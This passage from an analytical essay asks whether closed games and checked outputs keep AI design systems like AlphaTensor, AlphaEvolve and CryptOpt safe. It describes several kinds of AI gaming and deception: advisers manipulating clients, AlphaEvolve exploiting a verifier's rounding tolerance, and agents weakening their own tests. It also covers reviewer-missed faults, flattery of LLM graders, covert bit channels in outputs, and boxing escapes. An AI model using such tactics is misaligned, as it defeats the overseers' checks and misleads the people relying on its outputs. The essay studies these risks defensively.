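He was more worried about how people score advice. Suppose an adviser system can recommend plan A, which works 90 per cent of the time if the client follows it, or plan B, which works 70 per cent of the time if followed. The client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting A and a 90 per cent chance of accepting B. If developers score how well a plan works once adopted, A wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If they score actual results, B wins by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The system could also raise A's result to 0.72 by finding words that persuade 80 per cent of clients to accept it. Scoring actual results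 therefore rewards manipulation in a way that scoring each plan as if the client will follow it does not.

Design games use the safer kind of score. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method earned −47 regardless of whether anyone would ever download it.

Drexler acknowledged that AI services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose author had discussed Drexler's model with him over several months, treats the ideas as important but many of the conclusions as doubtful. One common objection is that a person who wants more money would gain more from an agent that can pursue that aim with little supervision than from a set of separate services. If so, developers will have reasons to give up bounded tasks even if they are safe.

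### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger analysed STEM AI, a proposal that comes closer to a closed game. Developers would train a powerful system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The aim is to keep it from learning about people, since a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much less able to trick anyone. Developers would also use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing, to check that the system was not modelling anything outside those subjects.

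Hubinger doubted that this restriction would be enough. He thought the best possible STEM AI would probably still develop instrumental goals that conflict with human interests, such as acquiring resources, which helps with almost any other aim. He also pointed out that a system that considers only its permitted subjects might build another model that considers everything else. Developers could try to stop the trained system from running any optimisation of its own, or to limit any such optimisation to the immediate step.

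The loophole exists because science and engineering are about the real world. A system that understands physics and electronics could infer a lot about the computer it runs on. TensorGame contains no physical facts, and its moves can't be used to build a model of anything.

Hubinger noted that STEM AI couldn't help with research on making AI systems safe for people, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. It might also increase the danger by speeding up development of the technology needed to build other advanced AI systems.

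### Goal-directed search in a small domain

In September 2021 two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated how far the safety of narrow systems extends. Ngo began by observing that AI systems had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. He hoped other systems could do valuable research in the same way before they became dangerous.

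Yudkowsky distinguished shallow problem-solving from deep problem-solving. A deep problem-solver searches for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, and he thought hard, unfamiliar problems in the real world would require this kind of search. Ngo suggested that a system might find the best plan for a hypothetical situation without choosing its words to cause any outcome. Yudkowsky replied that most of the danger lies in the search for plans. A search for plans that work in the real world can find plans that treat people as obstacles, and only a small change would turn such a planner into an agent.

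Chess programs also search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, and they are harmless. One reader of the exchange said this is because a chess program operates only on the states of a chessboard and its developers can specify its goal exactly. Neither is true of a request for a cure for cancer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many useful problems resemble chess. Matrix multiplication resembles it in both respects, while chip placement has a domain as limited as a chessboard, but engineers can specify the goal only approximately.

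*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the last in a series of published discussions, returned to the debate. Yudkowsky has also asked whether a system that solves scientific problems might contain something like a goal-directed mind that works backwards from the aim of predicting well. If it did, a harmless-looking task would not guarantee a harmless method. That guarantee would have to come from limits on what the system knows and can affect.

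### Circuits that used their surroundings

Two experiments with evolved electronics show how those limits can fail. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a slow electrical signal from a fast one. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs and makes new ones by copying the best with random changes. Thompson tested each design on a real field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. He limited the algorithm to 100 of the chip's logic cells and gave it no clock.

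The final circuit worked, but differently from a conventional digital design. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They must have influenced the rest through a physical effect that the chip's logic diagram doesn't show. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded it onto another part of the chip, and it was reliable only within the range of about 10 °C to which it was exposed during the search.

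In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger case. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal. Some of the circuits scored well by acting as radio receivers, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. Part of their score came from equipment that the researchers had never meant to include.

Neither algorithm had any information about radio or the physics of silicon. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need it, because it tries designs and keeps whatever scores well. Withholding information from a system therefore doesn't close its environment if the score is a physical measurement. A simulator that modelled only the chip's logic would have given Thompson's algorithm no stray physical effects to use, though the simulator might have had bugs.

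The experiments also exposed the circuits to the outside world only in limited ways. The circuits took in signals from their surroundings, but nothing in the experiments rewarded any effect on a person, and the designs were fragile.

### When the score is a running time

Some versions of the AlphaTensor and AlphaDev games included running time on real processors in the score. This weakens the first three premises a little. The timings carry information about the hardware, so AlphaTensor could tune its methods to a particular processor. The evaluator also has to run candidate code on a physical machine, which is an action in the world. And the score depends partly on the state of that machine, such as its clock speed.

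AlphaTensor's speed bonus compared each candidate with Strassen's method, timed alongside it, so physical effects outside the training environment might change the score. Suppose a candidate as fast as Strassen's method heated the processor enough to slow its clock before Strassen's turn. If Strassen's method then took 10 per cent longer, the candidate's bonus would rise from 1 point to 1.5. Training would favour code that produces heat, even though the network does not represent heat.

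The AlphaTensor team did not report anything like this. Testing on more machines, as they did, wouldn't necessarily expose the effect, since it could occur on each one. Engineers could look for it by timing the two methods in the opposite order or on separate processors.

The harm such an opening could cause depends on what it leads to. Timing connects the game to a processor's temperature, clock and memory, none of which offers a way to influence people. The code the evaluator runs could be a greater risk, but both systems' moves were so limited that no sequence of them could contact another computer.

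### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind the 48-multiplication method for 4 by 4 matrices, has far fewer restrictions on its moves because it writes programs in ordinary programming languages. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
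2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with several others to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the person has provided, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model proposes a change, usually as a passage of code to find and another to put in its place.
5. AlphaEvolve makes the change and runs the new program through the evaluator. It can start with easy tests to eliminate poor programs early.
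6. It adds promising programs to the database with their scores, then returns to step 2.

The database needs varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, or the search would keep refining a single idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques for this. Island models develop separate groups of programs in parallel. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, where types are defined by features such as length or complexity.

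The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce occasional better ones. The loop doesn't retrain either model, so its progress accumulates in the database. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models trained only on code. It could change one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

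### What Google uses it for

Novikov and colleagues report four uses within Google.

| Task | Score during the search | Check on the result | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Simulation based on past workloads | Recent workloads not used in the search | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Running time on real TPUs | Matrix sizes not used in the search | 23% faster; total training time down 1% |
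| Simplifying a TPU arithmetic circuit | Area and power | Verification and review by chip designers | Removes unnecessary bits |
| Speeding up attention, a central calculation in language models | Running time on GPUs | Random inputs, then expert confirmation for all inputs | 32% faster |

The data-centre result is a short formula. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the fraction of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's priority is

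−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and higher is better. Suppose a job needs two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with four free processors and 16 gigabytes gets −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with four free processors and 64 gigabytes gets −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The formula avoids the second machine because the job would take half of its processors and little of its memory, which could leave memory that no later job can use. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had already been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

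A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of data), a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The delivery company FM Logistic, an outside user, reported a 10.4 per cent improvement in routing efficiency.

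Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). InfoQ (2026) cautions that the performance figures in Google's announcement come from Google or its customers and that there are no independent benchmarks.

### What the language model brings with it

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can be as closed as AlphaTensor's. For many mathematical problems, it only runs a program, checks the object that the program constructs and returns a number. But Gemini models propose the programs, and Google trained those models on huge amounts of human writing, so the premise that the system has no information about the world is false.

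AlphaEvolve depends on this knowledge. Earlier evolutionary systems needed hand-written rules for changing programs, and Novikov and colleagues say the language model's "world knowledge" makes such rules unnecessary. In their tests on matrix multiplication, the system did markedly worse with only a small language model, or without background information in the prompt. Users add more information to the prompt by describing the problem and their goal in ordinary language, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how mathematicians and scientists work with AlphaEvolve.

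The premise about training is also weak when applied to AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor's network learned only from tensors, but AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, whose habits come from earlier training on other material. AlphaEvolve's evaluator doesn't remove those habits, because it only selects among the programs that Gemini proposes. So even with a closed evaluator, the argument can establish only that the search doesn't reward unwanted aims, not that the language model has none.

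Selecting programs by score gives them no advantage for including something hostile, but it doesn't penalize them for it either unless the evaluator checks for it. Suppose one program is 5 per cent faster than the current best, and another is equally fast but contains a hidden fault. The two get the same score unless the evaluator checks for that fault. The published failures are less sinister. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, for example, AlphaEvolve exploited a verifier's tolerance for rounding errors. No one has reported AlphaEvolve producing a program designed to harm its operators.

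In some uses, the evaluator isn't closed either. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity. The code it grades can include comments, so a flattering comment might raise the grade. People also revise evaluators between runs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Even if each run was closed, the score in later runs depended on how people reacted to earlier outputs. The same is true when engineers adjust the weights in AlphaChip's score.

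AlphaEvolve's outputs can affect its successors, because faster training code helps Google train later Gemini models. So far the reported effect is a 1 per cent reduction in training time, which doesn't change what those models learn.

Better verification would not restore the missing premises. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with formal verification, which uses a computer to check proofs. A valid proof can show that an algorithm meets its specification, but not what the agents know or which other systems they can reach.

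### How agents differ from a board-game player

An agent built on a language model carries out a task over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. In 2026, agents reached real systems during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. The table shows why their situation is so different from AlphaZero's.

| | Board-game player | Agent with computer access |
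|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The positions and rules of a game | Human writing on almost every subject, including computer security |
| Possible moves | Legal moves, as defined by the game | Any command that its computer will accept |
| Score in training or testing | The result of the game | Often success at a task on a realistic computer system |
| What keeps it inside | The game has no moves that lead outside | Permissions, network settings and other barriers |

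The rules of chess confine AlphaZero to making chess moves. The program ignores illegal moves, even when its neural network assigns them a high probability, and no chess move could open a network connection. Engineers therefore don't have to maintain a barrier between AlphaZero and the outside world.

An agent's computer usually has many routes to the outside, and engineers have to block each one. A wrong setting or an overlooked route can leave the environment open even if everyone involved believes it is closed. The agent may also have information about how such barriers work and where they tend to fail. Bird and Layzell's algorithm had no information about radio, yet it found a way to use a radio signal.

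## Does the risk depend on where the outputs go?

A closed environment limits what a system can do during training, but people take the finished designs out of it. The rival explanation is that safety depends on what those designs are and where they go. Two systems could use the same kind of network and search, and train in equally closed games, while one produced theorems and the other produced poisons. Their training would not explain why the second was so much more dangerous.

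A rough formula makes the argument easier to examine:

expected harm = p × q × n × h

Here p is the chance that a design is faulty or harmful, q is the chance that checks before use miss the problem, n is the number of times people use the design before they withdraw it, and h is the harm from each use. Training mainly affects p, while the destination largely determines q, n and h. Most of AlphaTensor's earliest games ended without a correct method, so p was close to 1, but the failures did no harm because nobody used them. A routine with a small chance of a fault could do far more damage if nobody tested it properly and millions of computers ran it.

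### One drug-design model, two purposes

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues at a drug-discovery company built something close to the poison-designing game. They took a model that designs medicines and normally penalises predicted toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. It proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the process was no different from the company's earlier work on new drugs.

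*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment therefore showed how easily people can redirect such a model, but not how toxic the molecules are. Predicted toxicity is a proxy score, so the top-scoring molecules are probably less toxic on average than predicted, just as the top-scoring design in any large search tends to perform worse than its score predicts.

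The closure argument applies equally to both versions of the model. Each scores molecules by a calculation that ignores people's reactions, so deceiving the operators wouldn't improve the score. But Urbina's team changed the score as well as the purpose, so the experiment isn't a pure test of the destination argument.

The same output can carry different risks depending on where it goes. A company that screens its candidate drugs for toxicity ends up with a list of molecules to avoid. That list makes medicines safer while it stays inside the company, but it would be dangerous if someone who wanted to poison people obtained it. Urbina and colleagues reduced this risk for their own results by publishing them as a warning and withholding the operational details.

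Checks made where the outputs are used reduce accidents, but they reduce misuse only if the people in charge of them want to prevent it. Engineers can rely on a chip designer to run the sign-off checks because the designer wants a working chip, but someone who wants a poison would use a toxicity test to find the toxic molecules.

### Where the three systems' outputs went

The table compares where the three systems' outputs go. The figure for AlphaDev is from Mankowitz and colleagues, who say the library has several million users, including universities and international companies.

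| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of output | Lists of coefficients | Short C++ functions | Positions of macros in a chip module |
| Check before use | An exact identity that anyone can recompute | Tests on every order pattern, code review and the library's own tests | Design software, sign-off checks and tests of finished chips |
| Number of users | No reported production use | Several million users of the library | Nearly 100 TPU customers, plus people who use services that run on TPUs |
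| Ease of withdrawal | Easy to stop using, impossible to recall once published | Maintainers can replace the code in the next release | Requires new masks and new chips |
| Who bears an error | Whoever runs the method | Programmers who never chose the routine, and their users | Mainly the chips' owners, through higher running costs |

A fault in a library spreads to many programs, while chip faults last a long time. Suppose a library routine gives a wrong answer once in every billion calls, and programs call it a trillion times a day. It produces 1,000 wrong answers a day, or 30,000 in total if the maintainers take 30 days to find and fix the fault. Even then, some programs will keep using the old version until someone rebuilds or updates them. A routine tested on only a sample of inputs, like AlphaDev's VarInt decoder, could fail in this way, but AlphaDev's fixed sorts can't, because their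 tests cover every order pattern.

Suppose that ten of the chip's modules each use 0.1 watts more than necessary, about 3 per cent of the power of a typical module in the 2021 AlphaChip paper. Each chip then wastes 1 watt, and 100,000 chips running for five years waste about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours. The chips still give correct answers, so no customer would report a fault, and the company couldn't move the macros even if an engineer noticed the waste in the first week.

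People usually check a design more thoroughly when they can't change it later. Chip engineers must finish their sign-off checks before they send a design to the factory, while LLVM's maintainers could accept a patch and keep revising the surrounding code for years. AlphaChip's outputs are therefore the hardest to withdraw but also go through some of the longest checks, so one row of the table isn't enough to rank the three systems.

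Published information is the hardest output to withdraw. An owner can switch off a wasteful chip, but nobody can recall a formula once other people have copied it. This would matter a great deal for a list of poisons, because a single copy may be enough for someone to cause harm, but it doesn't matter for AlphaTensor's multiplication methods.

### How much can a checked output carry?

Checks like these are meant to catch mistakes. A system trying to influence people would be harder to guard against, because it could search for outputs that pass every check and still serve its purpose. AlphaTensor has no information about people and no message to convey to them. Its outputs are still a useful test case, because we can calculate how much information any system in its place could convey through them.

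One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A rank-49 method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices uses 49 multiplications, each with three lists of 16 coefficients, for a total of 49 × 3 × 16 = 2,352 coefficients. If each coefficient is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, it takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits to write down, so the whole method takes at most about 5,461 bits. A system that could choose the coefficients freely could use them to send about 680 characters of text.

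But almost every way of filling them in fails the check. Choosing one of the roughly 14,000 distinct methods that Fawzi and colleagues found conveys about 14 bits (log₂ 14,000), enough for two letters in a standard seven-bit code. The check removes nearly all of the system's freedom, and nobody has to work out what a hidden message might look like.

The figure of 14 bits leaves out several other choices:

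| Choice | Why it doesn't affect correctness | Additional bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the 49 terms | A sum is the same in any order | 209 |
| Signs within each term | Reversing the signs of two of its three lists leaves the term unchanged | 98 |
| Symmetric variants | Reordering the matrices' rows and columns, or changing their signs, turns one valid method into another | Up to 25 |
| Undiscovered methods | Nobody knows how many there are | Unknown |

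The first entry is the logarithm of the number of possible orders, 49 × 48 × … × 1. The second is two bits for each of the 49 terms, because the signs in each term can be written four ways.

A method involves three sets of four positions: the rows of A, the columns of A (which correspond to the rows of B) and the columns of B. There are 384 ways to reorder four positions and choose a sign for each, so three sets give 384³, or about 57 million, combinations. These fall into groups of eight, and all the combinations in a group have the same effect. The matrices can also exchange roles in six ways, which brings the total to about 42 million variants of a typical method. Fawzi and colleagues count all of them as a single method. Other changes of basis may add more.

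The recipient can remove most of this freedom by rewriting each method in a standard form. One rule could put the terms in numerical order, and another could make the first non-zero number in each term's u and v lists positive. Fawzi and colleagues used the sign rule during training to avoid redundant computation on equivalent moves. A program could also generate the 42 million variants and keep the one that comes first numerically.

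Undiscovered methods are harder to deal with. Each doubling of the number of methods a system can find adds one bit, so a system with a private collection of a trillion methods could convey about 40 bits. The 5,461-bit limit also applies only to methods whose coefficients stay between −2 and 2. AlphaTensor played many games in other bases, and converting a solution back can produce coefficients outside that range, so the limit may not hold exactly for some of the 14,000 methods.

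A few bits can still have a large effect. AlphaTensor's 4 by 4 methods differ widely in their rounding errors, and a hostile system could use its 14 bits to pick one of the worst. Users can prevent this by fixing a rule in advance, such as taking the method with the lowest stability factor. Elsewhere even one bit might be too much, since an adviser needs only one to tell a government which of two policies to adopt.

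### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky described an extreme case of a checked output, a hypothetical machine called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of mathematics. A computer can check each step of a formal ZF proof.

The oracle is the final design in an imagined argument between Alice and Bob about an AI that only answers questions. Alice keeps adding restrictions, and Bob keeps finding ways around them. When she proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, he suggests that it might control the radio waves through the currents in its own circuits. She then proposes running it inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware or about humans, but he answers that it could learn a lot from its own code. Finally, she limits its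 answers to a few bits and fixes the time at which it gives them.

By this stage Alice wants to ask the AI which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob says people couldn't trust the answer, because if they had made a mistake in the system's goals, it might choose the policy that helped a future hostile AI.

Alice's final design doesn't depend on trusting the AI. People choose a theorem in advance, the AI submits a proof, and a verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The operators then destroy the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work. If the verifier has no bugs, the AI can't get it to output 1 for a statement that has no proof. The AI could still withhold a proof, so people would learn little from a 0, but its only remaining influence is choosing whether to submit a valid proof.

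Bob then complains that the machine is useless. It could tell people whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof in ZF, but he doesn't see how that would save the world. In his experience, most of the work in AI safety research is deciding which theorems to prove. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, and perhaps outline a safe AI design. That would help much more, but it would again give the AI a wide choice of outputs, and Bob fears that the AI could hide a fatal flaw in the design.

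Bob wants a machine that could protect humanity from other AI systems, which is a very high standard for usefulness. Engineers usually want much less, but even AlphaTensor's users would find the oracle too restrictive. If they asked whether 4 by 4 matrices could be multiplied modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, the oracle could answer only yes or no. They need the method itself, so they have to accept whatever freedom remains in the choice of coefficients.

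The trade-off is worse where people can't write down in advance what they want. The requirement for a sorting routine can be stated in a sentence, but no one has formally stated what makes a chip layout good or a research plan wise, so a proof checker can't verify either quality.

### A search that ends in a proof

Cryptographic software shows that an output can be both useful and provably correct. To set up a secure connection, a web browser does arithmetic on very large numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. With Curve25519, one of the most common systems, it multiplies numbers of about 255 bits. Tests could never cover all the possible pairs, which number more than 10¹⁵⁰. AlphaDev's method of testing every order pattern would not help either, because the code does arithmetic.

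Fiat Cryptography generates code for this arithmetic together with a proof that the code is correct. All major browsers use some of its code. The proof used to cover only an intermediate program, which an ordinary compiler then turned into processor instructions. A compiler can introduce errors, and it often produces slower code than an expert would write by hand. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the compiler with a random search and a checker.

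The search uses no neural network. It begins with 20 randomly chosen correct versions of a routine and makes 1,000 random changes to each, then another 180,000 to the best one. A change might swap one instruction for an equivalent or move an operation earlier. After every change, the program times the old and new versions on the real processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower.

Every change should preserve correctness, but the checker doesn't rely on this. It works through the intermediate program and the final instructions using symbols instead of numbers, and labels each intermediate value. It rewrites expressions in a standard form, so x + y and y + x get the same label. If the two programs' outputs have the same labels, the programs agree on every input. Kuepper and colleagues used Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to prove that the checker never accepts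 an incorrect program, though it may reject a correct one if it can't establish that the two programs are equivalent.

A user therefore doesn't need to trust the search, and the guarantee would be just as strong if a neural network or a hostile programmer replaced it. Checking is also quick. It took 0.29 seconds on average for multiplication in Curve25519, and about five minutes for the slowest routine.

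On average, CryptOpt's routines ran 1.74 times as fast as code produced by GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code produced by Clang, two widely used compilers. But when used in the complete Curve25519 calculation of OpenSSL, a popular cryptographic library, CryptOpt's code was about 1 per cent faster than one version handwritten by experts and about 1 per cent slower than another.

The proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor, so it can't rule out a flaw in the physical chip. It also assumes that the calling program has put the inputs in the right registers and supplied valid memory addresses, much as AlphaDev's swap function assumes that two of its values are already in order. The proof doesn't cover speed, which was only measured, and for two of the larger number systems CryptOpt's multiplication routine was slightly slower than GCC's.

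Timing matters for security too, because an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Kuepper and colleagues argue that their code prevents this, since it has no branches and none of its memory addresses depend on secrets. They argue this in prose, and the Coq theorem doesn't cover it.

The proof also can't show that the specification was worth implementing. One test case was arithmetic for SIKE, an encryption scheme intended to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers broke SIKE in 2022 with an ordinary computer, so a program can do SIKE's arithmetic correctly and still provide no security. A proof is also impossible without a specification. The team used the search to speed up code from the main Bitcoin cryptography library, and the result was about 4 per cent faster than the library's handwritten instructions. They couldn't verify it because Fiat Cryptography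 had no matching program to compare it with.

A system also has more room for choice when writing verified code than when finding a multiplication method. CryptOpt's routine for multiplying in Curve25519 has about 173 instructions. If 100 of them each had one equally correct alternative, the choice among the resulting programs could convey 100 bits. All of those programs would compute the right answers, which is what browser users need. Someone worried about hidden messages would also have to put the code in a standard form.

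### Designs that speed up AI

Some outputs help develop AI itself, and their combined effect may matter more than any single design. Fawzi and colleagues tuned some of AlphaTensor's methods for machine-learning processors, AlphaChip has placed macros in TPUs, and AlphaEvolve has shortened the training of Google's Gemini models.

Each of these designs passed a check that the multiplication was correct or that the chip met its timing targets. None of the checks covered whether faster AI development was a good thing. That question doesn't fit naturally into a code review or a sign-off check, because any one design makes so little difference to the answer.

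The effects reported so far are small. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent speed-up of one calculation cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that even eliminating the calculation would cut training time by only about 5 per cent. AlphaTensor's tuned methods are also limited, because engineers would have to repeat the search for each new processor.

Savings in many calculations can add up. Ten savings of 1 per cent each would shorten training by almost 10 per cent, and 50 would shorten it by about 40 per cent. The most important factor is how much each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. If every generation cuts the next one's development time by 1 per cent, the tenth still takes 91 per cent as long as the first. With cuts of 20 per cent, it takes only 13 per cent as long. The first case looks like ordinary engineering progress, but in the second, people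 would soon have far less time to test each system before its successor arrived.

There is good reason to attribute only a small part of the acceleration to the three systems, because these gains might have come anyway. Flip graphs now match or beat AlphaTensor's records, simulated annealing often produces better layouts than AlphaChip, and human engineers speed up AI hardware all the time. But anyone making the destination argument still has to count AI development as a destination, even when every individual design is correct and harmless.

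### When an output can change its destination

A more basic objection to the formula at the start is that if a system can shape its outputs to influence the people who receive them, the chance of passing the checks and the number of uses both depend partly on the system. The formula treats them as facts about the destination, which people control.

Suppose reviewers miss one faulty design in ten. If one design in 100 is faulty, and the faults are unrelated to what reviewers look for, one design in 1,000 will be both faulty and approved. Now suppose developers train the system on the reviewers' decisions. Training will discourage the faults that reviewers notice, but not the ones they miss. If a fault that reviewers always miss also makes a design look faster, it may spread to, say, a fifth of all designs. Then 200 designs in 1,000 will be faulty and approved, even though the reviewers are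 as careful as before.

This can happen without any intention to deceive, as it did with the programs that exploited their timers. A system that knows about people could go further and write whatever makes approval more likely. AlphaDev supplied only instructions for the sorting patch, and people did everything else, including changing one of the library's tests. A language-model agent could do all of that work itself, which would let it choose which benchmarks to report, answer the reviewers' questions, and weaken a test that its own code had to pass.

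An output can also affect who uses it. Persuasive advice may reach readers it wasn't meant for, and convenient code may end up in programs that need a higher standard of safety than its first users did. Developers who judged the risk by the original destination would then underestimate it.

Defenders of the destination argument can reply that a good destination is one where persuasion doesn't work. No choice of coefficients will get an incorrect multiplication method past an exact check, and comments or explanations have no effect on CryptOpt's checker. This reply works for formulas and for code with a complete specification. It is much weaker for policy advice, research plans and large programs, because the people who receive them have to rely on their own judgement, which a capable system might learn to influence.
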